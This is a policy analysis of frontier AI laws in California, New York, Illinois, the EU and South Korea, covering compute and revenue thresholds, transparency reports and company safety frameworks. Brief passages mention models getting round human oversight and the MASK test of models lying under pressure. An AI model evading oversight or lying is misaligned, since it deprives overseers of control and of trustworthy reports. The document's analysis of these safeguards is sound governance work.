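Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two have a numerical estimate above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were above 10^25.

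Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how these numbers would grow. It extended past trends in spending on the largest training run, the price of computing, the length of runs, and the way compute is spread across models. The table gives the projected number of notable models above 10^26 operations.

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after current building projects | about 10 | 61 |
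| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | about 80 | 528 |

These figures count a base model and everything built on it as one model. The number of releases that require a transparency report could be much higher, because each substantially modified version needs its own. The projection also leaves out models that companies never reveal, although a developer can have duties for a model it uses only internally.

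There is little later evidence. In a summary updated since July 2026, Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but it still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and at that growth rate the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Either growth has slowed or companies now publish too little for outsiders to identify the largest runs.

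Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually publish more, but they often omit the number of training tokens. When they do, the formula can be used to calculate how many tokens a model would need to cross each threshold. The parameter counts below come from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* and two technical reports by the Chinese company DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

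| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 operations | Tokens needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | up to 16 billion | at least 104 trillion | at least 1,040 trillion |

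Kimi K3 would need about ten times as many training tokens as Kimi K2 to reach the American threshold through pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning also counts toward the threshold and could make up some of the difference. If Kimi K3 had 30 trillion training tokens, its pretraining took about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, and reinforcement learning would have to add more than four times that amount. All three of the 2026 models in the table are therefore probably below the threshold in the state laws.

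They are still strong models. Moonshot AI reports that its Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the findings at the start of the Act, California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that it might then have to legislate again.

### What training compute misses

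Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, that model's base version performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, with at most a third as many active parameters. If both were trained on the same amount of data, it would need at most a third of the compute. DeepSeek attributes part of this improvement to better selection of training data, which a count of operations does not measure.

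Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. A model that needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations under the old methods would need about 4.8 × 10^25 under the new ones, so it would fall outside the law's scope while being just as capable.

A very large training run can also produce an unremarkable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked other companies' improvements in training methods. Developers with little compute have the most to gain from such improvements. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and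 Zhipu AI combined, and that greater efficiency helps developers with less compute stay competitive.

Distillation is another way to build a capable model with little training compute. A large "teacher" model writes answers to many questions, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate them. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. A student with 30 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens that include the teacher's answers, would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

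The student may have acquired much of the teacher's skill in chemistry or hacking, but the state definitions do not seem to count the teacher's compute. They count the compute used on one model and its modifications, and a student trained from scratch is a new model. A company that trained both is still a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it can release the student without a transparency report.

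Compute that a model uses after training does not count toward the threshold. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better when they have more time. A user who lets a model work on a software vulnerability for a day, or runs a thousand copies at once, may get results that the developer never saw in a short test, even though the model's training compute is unchanged. The extra compute affects performance enough that Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

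For other models with undisclosed compute, Epoch AI relies on benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses that curve to estimate the compute of the others from their scores. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one DeepSeek model, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

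Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Allowing for the average error, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so an outsider cannot tell whether GPT-4.5 is above the legal threshold for a frontier model. Neither the California nor the Illinois Act requires a transparency report to state the model's training compute. Each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and a developer that wrongly decides it has not will publish nothing that could reveal the mistake.

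### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They argue that officials should not use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. The state laws largely follow that design. Crossing 10^26 operations obliges a large developer to assess the model against capability thresholds set in the developer's own framework, but it does not legally classify the model as dangerous.

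Sara Hooker is more sceptical, arguing in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

The filter argument is convincing for large but harmless models, since their developers lose little by writing a few unnecessary documents. It is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because models that the first filter misses don't reach any later review. Defenders can answer that new dangers will usually appear first in the largest models, so disclosure about those models gives officials some warning before models trained with less compute catch up. That is reasonable if the delay is long enough for officials to act, but efficiency gains and distillation both shorten it.

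An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments removed this power to address opponents' concerns, and also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. A state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

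### The European and South Korean thresholds

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold with a different legal effect. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings the heaviest duties. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite meeting the threshold.

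The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors including the model's parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. A capable model trained with relatively little compute can therefore come under the strictest European rules, if the Commission notices it and can show why it qualifies. The Act's recitals also count compute used to generate synthetic training data toward the threshold. For a distilled model, this should include at least the compute used to produce the teacher model's answers, but it does not clearly include the compute used to train the teacher.

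Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The company that added 10^22 operations to a model of 3 × 10^26 is far below that threshold, because it would need more than 10^26. On Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times the compute of the base model and would be well above the threshold. So would the company that added 9 × 10^25 operations to a base of 3 × 10^25 and fell outside California's definition.

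South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and a presidential decree sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The act's safety duties apply to AI systems that are at or above this threshold and also meet criteria the science minister sets, taking account of the state of the technology and the level of risk. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way to respond to safety incidents.

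| | California and Illinois | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations | At least 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | A foundation model becomes a frontier model | The law presumes systemic risk, and the provider can contest this | The system qualifies if it also meets the minister's criteria |
| Models below it | Outside the law | The Commission can designate them | Outside the safety duties |
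| Who can change it | The legislature | The Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or the member states | The government, by decree |

The lower European threshold matters in practice for the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3 would cross it with about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly as many as Moonshot AI used for the much smaller Kimi K2. If Moonshot AI supplies Kimi K3 in the European Union, the presumption of systemic risk therefore very likely applies, but in California the model probably requires no transparency report.

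## Revenue thresholds: which companies carry the full duties

Training compute determines whether the state laws apply to a developer. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million carry the full duties.

### What each tier owes

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts, plus summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
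| Critical safety incidents | Must report them | Must report them |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or its management | Also banned if they concern compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Frontier AI framework | None | Must write, publish and follow one, and review it yearly |
| Risks from internal use | No summaries | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
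| Extra duties in New York | None | Ownership statement and a share of the oversight office's costs |
| Extra duties in Illinois | None | Ownership statement, a fee and a yearly audit |

A smaller developer might report that its model handles French and Korean, produces text and images, and may not be used for fraud. It does not have to say whether anyone tested the model's knowledge of pathogens, and the statutes do not require it to run such a test. Both tiers have the same duty to report incidents, although the penalty clauses name only large developers.

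### How the revenue test works

Gross revenue is what a company takes in before it subtracts any costs, so a lab that loses $5 billion a year can still be a large frontier developer. Investment is not revenue, so a lab that has raised $5 billion but sold nothing doesn't qualify unless it has an affiliate with enough revenue. Revenue counts wherever in the world it is earned and whether or not it comes from AI.

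The statutes don't define "gross revenue", which could matter for a lab that sells through another company. Suppose customers pay a cloud provider $600 million for access to a lab's models, and the provider keeps a fifth. The lab exceeds the revenue threshold if the full $600 million counts as its revenue, but not if only its $480 million share does.

The statutes measure revenue by calendar year, although the law firm Steptoe describes the period as the preceding fiscal year. A company whose accounting year ends in June would have to recalculate its revenue for January to December.

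A lab that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $450 million in 2026 would be a frontier developer throughout 2027, but not a large one. Raising $2 billion from investors would not change that, because investment does not count as revenue.

If the lab's sales pass $500 million in October 2027 and finish the year at $600 million, it owes only the lighter duties until the end of December. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer and must have a published framework that day, because the statutes include no grace period for writing one. Illinois law allows 90 days before the audit duty begins, so that duty would begin on 31 March.

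The framework must cover all the lab's frontier models, including the one already released. The lab does not have to publish risk summaries for that older model unless it deploys a substantially modified version. If revenue falls to $480 million in 2028, the lab returns to the lighter tier in January 2029.

The delay matters most for a company that grows fast. A lab that sold $300 million of services in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 could release its most capable model in November 2027 without publishing any risk assessment.

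A small unit of a very large company gets no such delay. For example, a 30-person research subsidiary with no sales, owned by a retailer with revenue of $80 billion, would become a large frontier developer as soon as it started training a model that will exceed 10^26 operations. If the retailer then sold the subsidiary to its own staff, the subsidiary's status would be less clear. The definition combines the revenue of a developer and "its affiliates" in the preceding year, but does not specify whether a former owner still counts.

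### Who counts as an affiliate

In all three statutes, an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. That includes parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. None of them defines "control."

Federal securities rules use nearly the same phrase and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, by contract or otherwise. If courts borrow that meaning, an investor with a fifth of the shares and one board seat would usually not be an affiliate, but one with a contractual right to choose the chief executive might be. Steptoe, however, warns that affiliates could include major investors. The definition could determine which tier applies to a start-up with $30 million in sales and a technology giant among its backers.

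### Which companies are in

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the compute test, and the best-known developers easily meet the first. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each take in more than $100 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic each took in billions in 2025. xAI meets the revenue test through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 and earns billions from rocket launches and satellite internet. The compute test is harder for outsiders to apply because most of these companies don't publish their compute figures.

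| Company | Revenue above $500 million? | Model above 10^26 operations? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX | Yes, on Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Large |
| Anthropic | Yes | Probably, on a speculative Epoch AI estimate for Claude Opus 4 | Large |
| OpenAI | Yes | Very probably, though the estimate for GPT-4.5 falls on both sides of the line | Large |
| Google | Yes, through Alphabet | Very probably, but undisclosed | Large |
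| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Uncertain | Large if any of their models qualifies |
| Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | Uncertain | Probably not, for the models examined above | Probably outside the laws |
| Safe Superintelligence | No product on sale as of 2025 | Unknown | Smaller frontier developer at most, unless it has a rich affiliate |

The affiliate test can be hard to apply to foreign companies such as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total, but High-Flyer does not publish full accounts. Revenue will matter only if DeepSeek trains a model above the compute threshold.

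New York's new oversight office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed ownership statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The list should make it easier to tell which companies carry the full duties, but it will omit any company that wrongly believes it is below either threshold and so doesn't file.

### How the tests changed

In early July 2025, California's bill had no revenue threshold and put the full duties on anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Amendments that month added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, the legislature had raised the threshold to $500 million in response to opponents and required a shorter transparency report from developers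 below it. A lab with $300 million in revenue would have had the full duties under the July amendments but now has very few.

New York originally based coverage on spending. The December 2025 text covered a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models, according to a summary on JD Supra. It also counted distilled models as frontier models if their training used more than $5 million of computing power. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped distilled models and adopted California's two tiers.

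A spending test covers different companies than a revenue test does, and which companies it covers can change as computing gets cheaper. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, used 40% of the time, needs about 69 million hours to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million. At $1.40 an hour, it costs $97 million and falls below a $100 million threshold, even though the model is no less capable. A revenue test avoids this problem, and most companies already calculate revenue for their accounts. But revenue measures how well a company sells, which is less closely tied to what its models can do than spending is.

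Lawyers disagree about the effect of the change. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) suggested that California's two tiers might cover more companies than New York's original test, while Morrison Foerster writes that the amendment narrowed the class of large developers in New York. Both can be right, because a frontier developer with low revenue now has some duties regardless of what it spent on training, but one that spent $400 million on training and earned $50 million no longer has the full set of duties.

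### The yearly review

Before it was amended, California's bill let the attorney general change the definition by regulation, but not to cover less well-resourced developers or developers well behind the frontier. An attorney general who concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk was to report this to the legislature, which would have had to pass a new statute to cover them.

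The enacted law replaces this power with advice. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must take into account the five considerations that the attorney general would have had to weigh:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, with a preference for matching a federal definition where that suits the Act's purposes;
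- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell that it will be covered, ideally before training begins;
- how simple the test is to apply;
- whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer.

The last three considerations favour tests based on a single number. Revenue is simple, and outsiders can check it for listed companies, though often not for private ones. Compute gives good early warning but is hard for outsiders to check. None of the five considerations directly concerns how dangerous the models are. That comes in only through the department's general instruction to keep the definitions in line with technological developments and the scientific literature.

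The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public comments. In August, the state's register of agency reports still listed no report under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight", so parts of the law other than the definitions may also change.

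Even if the department reports promptly in January 2027 and the legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the new definitions would normally not take effect until January 2028. The attorney general could have changed the definition without waiting for a bill. But a regulation that brings new companies under a law is easier to challenge in court than a statute, and elected legislators arguably should decide which companies the law covers.

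The other two states will review their laws later. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the New York Act, requires the oversight office to include any recommended updates in a yearly report starting in January 2028. Illinois requires a similar report starting in January 2029.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The revenue test moves the state laws part of the way toward regulating companies, with less attention to individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

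One argument for setting thresholds by company finances rather than training compute is that compute is hard to count. A law would have to say whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, and whether every use of a model that keeps learning after release counts as training. Legislators could settle these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their work around the rules. A company also changes more slowly than its models, and a legislator without technical training can understand its spending.

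Their stronger argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model, so rules that apply to models one at a time would miss them. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable autonomous model that can't help make biological weapons and a weaker model that can. Each could be tolerable alone, but the two together are dangerous.

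Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it. Similarly, a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, which is one reason American law regulates many financial firms at the company level. A drug company, by contrast, can do little to make a pill riskier after shipping it.

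They also reject rules aimed at particular uses of AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influenced decisions about jobs, loans and other services. As they read the bill, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad.

One sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Under this definition, developers could report any dangerous new capabilities at regular intervals, and nobody would have to decide whether an updated system counts as a "new model".

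The state laws are a hybrid. A company must train a qualifying model before any duties apply, but its framework must then cover company-wide matters such as internal governance and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, but the laws still leave gaps of the sort Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. For example, a framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights, but it doesn't have to cover the theft of a training method.

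### Where the revenue test goes wrong

Revenue is a poor guide to the resources of a lab funded by investors. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A lab in that position could spend $1.5 billion a year on research and still have only the lighter duties, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold would cover it. Conversely, a software company with revenue of $2 billion that spends $200 million on a single qualifying model is large under the state laws but would fall below the spending threshold.

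Revenue thresholds can also miss developers that give their models away, because an open-weight model can have millions of users and earn its developer almost nothing. A risk assessment before release is especially valuable for these models because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them, yet a low-revenue developer does not have to publish one.

Foreign developers are not exempt. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California has no such express limit. In practice, a foreign developer's revenue can be hard to verify. An American official can look up Alphabet's revenue in minutes but may have no way to check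 the accounts of a private company in Hangzhou.

A fixed threshold also gives companies just below it a reason to delay revenue. A lab on track to end the year at $495 million, for example, could put off a $10 million contract from December to January and stay in the lighter tier for another year. This incentive is probably weak for a fast-growing company, which will cross the threshold soon anyway, and stronger in Illinois, where crossing it brings a yearly audit. Legislators could average revenue over three years, but that would be slower to catch fast-growing labs. A lab with revenue of $300 million, $450 million and $600 million would average only $450 million. A grace period for writing the first framework would make the change in duties less abrupt, with less of a drawback.

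Companies might also split up to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long had ways to treat related companies as one, and that such schemes would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier. The affiliate rule already combines related companies' revenue, but not their compute. New York and Illinois, however, define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which might cover two sister companies that share a training run. California's law has no such definition.

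### The case for sparing small firms

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. If writing a framework, assessing risks and paying lawyers cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10% for one earning $20 million. Heavy duties could discourage new competitors and leave the market to the largest companies. In the Act's findings, archived by AGORA, California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also approves of heavier duties for larger firms, provided the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators have limited time and expertise, and should use both where the risks are greatest.

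This is a good reason to exempt small companies, but the companies the revenue test exempts today are not small in the ordinary sense. At $2 per chip-hour, the lab with the 3 × 10^26 model spent about $417 million on its training run, so the cost of writing a framework would be tiny by comparison. The legislature's phrase doesn't describe such a lab well either, since the lab may have low revenue and still be at the frontier.

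The exemption will make more sense if computing keeps getting cheaper. If prices fell by 30% a year for five years, 10^26 operations would cost about $23 million, and small firms could cross the compute threshold. A test that counted either revenue or research spending would still exempt those firms while covering well-funded labs that have nothing to sell. The Department of Technology could recommend such a test under its current instructions, because the statute directs it to keep the "large" category for "well-resourced" developers.

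## Published safety frameworks and model reports

The state laws list subjects that large frontier developers must address in their published frameworks, and they make those frameworks legally binding. They do not specify how safe a frontier model has to be.

California's bill originally called these documents "safety and security protocols". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments in September 2025 recast them as frameworks.

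### The ten subjects of a framework

Under the California Act, as archived by AGORA, the framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations, based on the results of those assessments;
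4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by insiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
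9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold for biological risk at a model helping untrained volunteers complete 50% of the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and promises to put filters on any model that reaches it. If volunteers complete 60% of the steps with a new model, the developer breaks the law by releasing it without filters. If the developer had set the threshold at 90%, the same release would have been legal.

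New York's law lists the same ten subjects but requires more detail. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a framework "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, whereas California's only "describes how" the developer "approaches" it. For example, the sentence "we may seek outside advice where appropriate" describes an approach to using third parties, but it is hardly a detailed account of how a company handles them. A detailed account would presumably cover when evaluators come in, what access they get and who reads their findings.

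New York does not require companies to use outside evaluators, and a company might comply by stating clearly that it uses none. No court has interpreted the New York wording, which is not yet in force. If companies publish one framework for all three states, as seems likely, New York's wording could also lead them to give more detail in California.

Both states require companies to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need state approval for the change, and neither law sets a standard for the justification.

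The 30 days also allow a company to act on a change to its framework before publishing it. A developer could drop a promise of outside testing on 1 March, release a model without that testing on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. The statutes do not specify whether the old promise binds the company until the new text is public.

### What a transparency report must contain

The examples in the table are invented, but each would probably satisfy the wording of the California and New York laws on transparency reports.

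| Required item | Who must include it | A minimal example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | All frontier developers | A web address |
| A way for people to contact the developer | All frontier developers | An email address |
| Release date | All frontier developers | 3 March 2027 |
| Languages | All frontier developers | English, French and Korean |
| Types of output | All frontier developers | Text and images |
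| Intended uses | All frontier developers | General assistance and coding |
| General restrictions on use | All frontier developers | No fraud or weapons development |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers only | "We tested for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks." |
| Summary of the results | Large developers only | "The model stayed below our thresholds." |
| Extent of third-party involvement | Large developers only | "One outside firm tested the cyber safeguards for a week." |
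| Other steps taken under the framework | Large developers only | "Our safety committee reviewed the results." |

A compliant report could therefore fit on one page. Large developers usually publish far more in a system card, a long technical document that accompanies a release. The laws let them include the required items there.

A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the developer's own framework defines what counts as a substantial modification, and companies have chosen different tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a further assessment if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

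Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists several separate triggers for a report, "as appropriate", including a substantial increase in computing resources and a change that materially increases capabilities in a relevant risk area. If an update made a model much better at hacking but the company still trusted its safeguards, Meta's test would seem to call for a report, while Google's might not.

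### Redactions, internal use and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted version for five years. For example, a developer could remove the names of pathogens from a biology test on public safety grounds, but it would find it harder to justify removing the fact that the model had crossed a threshold.

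The California Act's redaction rule applies only to what a company has written. The Act requires summaries of assessments, so a company can leave out an awkward detail instead of redacting it, and it does not have to explain the omission. The Act also does not require the company to send the unredacted version to the state.

xAI (2025), in a framework dated two days before the California Act took effect, reserved the right to redact information to protect its "intellectual property". That is a broader category than trade secrets, because it includes patents and copyrights, which the Act does not mention.

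Internal use of a model can be risky well before its release. A company might start using a new model on its own code in February and release it in June. Under the default schedule for internal-use summaries, the company would send California a summary of any assessment within about three months. But the Act allows another "reasonable schedule", and a company could argue that six months was reasonable.

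The Act requires a summary of "any assessment", which could mean a company that has done no assessment has nothing to send. But the company's framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, so skipping a promised assessment would be a separate violation.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff who need to know. The office's yearly public report covers safety incidents and does not have to mention internal use, so outsiders may learn nothing about what the summaries contain unless a company publishes similar material itself. Meta has promised authorities faster updates if it sees relevant capabilities increase at an unprecedented rate.

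The ban on materially false or misleading statements reaches further than the published documents. On the wording, it also covers interviews and legislative testimony.

The exception protects a statement made in good faith that was also reasonable under the circumstances. A developer might announce that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests when the true figure was 70%:

- If executives knew the true figure, they did not act in good faith, and the exception does not apply.
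- If they believed the figure but nobody had made an obvious check of the test software, they acted in good faith but probably not reasonably, so the exception still fails.
- If a careful test produced the figure and researchers later found a flaw that nobody could have expected, the exception should apply.

A report that described three passed tests and left out a failed fourth could be misleading even if every sentence was true. But a statement such as "we consider the risk acceptable" is very hard to prove false, because it expresses the company's judgement by a standard the company chose.

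### Binding promises and the incentive to be vague

A law that requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks can penalize the more careful company. A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing for every model breaks the law if it allows only three weeks for one release, while a competitor that promises "appropriate testing" complies after spending two days on it. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework therefore has good reason to replace "will" with "may".

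Commercial pressure adds to this incentive. The newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays an argument that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, even at a company that initially put safety first.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the California Act against ten principles on a four-level scale. It found that the Act aligned with them only partially or vaguely, and concluded that the Act provides "disclosure of intent" where the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. ARI quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

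The main reply to complaints about vague frameworks is that publication exposes them to scrutiny. Researchers can compare a vague framework with a competitor's, journalists can ask why it contains no numbers, and business customers can choose the company that promised more. Brookings argues that yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a "continuous feedback loop". It also says the catastrophic risk standard creates a duty of care for courts to evaluate. That goes too far, since the Act defines catastrophic risk but does not require developers to keep it below any level.

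The reply holds only if frameworks are detailed enough to compare and companies lose something when theirs compares badly. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail as a choice California still has to make as it implements the law.

A firm commitment to add expensive safeguards once a model crosses a threshold gives the company a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. More precise wording does not remove this incentive as long as the company runs the tests itself.

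### What the companies promised

The 2026 frameworks contain both firm and vague promises. On 28 May, OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document separate from its existing voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The new document is OpenAI's framework under the California Act and the public summary of its European framework.

OpenAI's framework sorts capabilities into tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date constrains OpenAI, because if it compared each model with the latest chatbots, the baseline would keep rising and a model might never seem to add much danger.

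OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. But it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier, and its framework does not give the test scores that inform that judgment. Its tiers for harmful manipulation, and most of those for loss of control, are "exploratory". OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. This probably satisfies California's law but will be harder to defend as a detailed description in New York.

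Google allows itself more discretion because it can consider what other publicly available models can do when deciding whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This is logical for a single release, but if every developer reasoned the same way, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

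Google's version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, also added thresholds for "significant" harm below the existing ones for "severe" harm. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the earlier warning and stronger security against insiders, but found that Google had not explained how significant and severe harm differ in practice for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or said who can block a deployment.

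Meta names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who decide whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, in the framework it published with *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* on 8 April 2026. This makes clear who is responsible, though both work for the company that wants to release the model. Meta chooses evaluations according to each model's capabilities and the latest research, rather than using a fixed set.

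### The limits that xAI dropped

xAI's framework of December 2025 stated that it complied with the California Act and contained two numerical limits for deployment:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry.
- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

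Limits like these can be precise without being strict. A model that lied in 499 of 1,000 test cases would have passed the honesty limit, which is a very low bar. A company can therefore meet a demand for numbers by choosing easy ones, but outsiders can at least see how weak those limits are and criticise them.

The version dated 30 June (xAI, 2026) contains neither limit. It says that xAI will proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and it refers to "risk tiers" without defining them. It is fuller in other ways. xAI added harmful manipulation, promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and took hacking much more seriously. In December, xAI wrote that its models were still worse than a human professional at offensive hacking, and that it relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse. By June, it considered frontier models already able to give attackers meaningful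 help, and it described further safeguards, including filters and monitoring.

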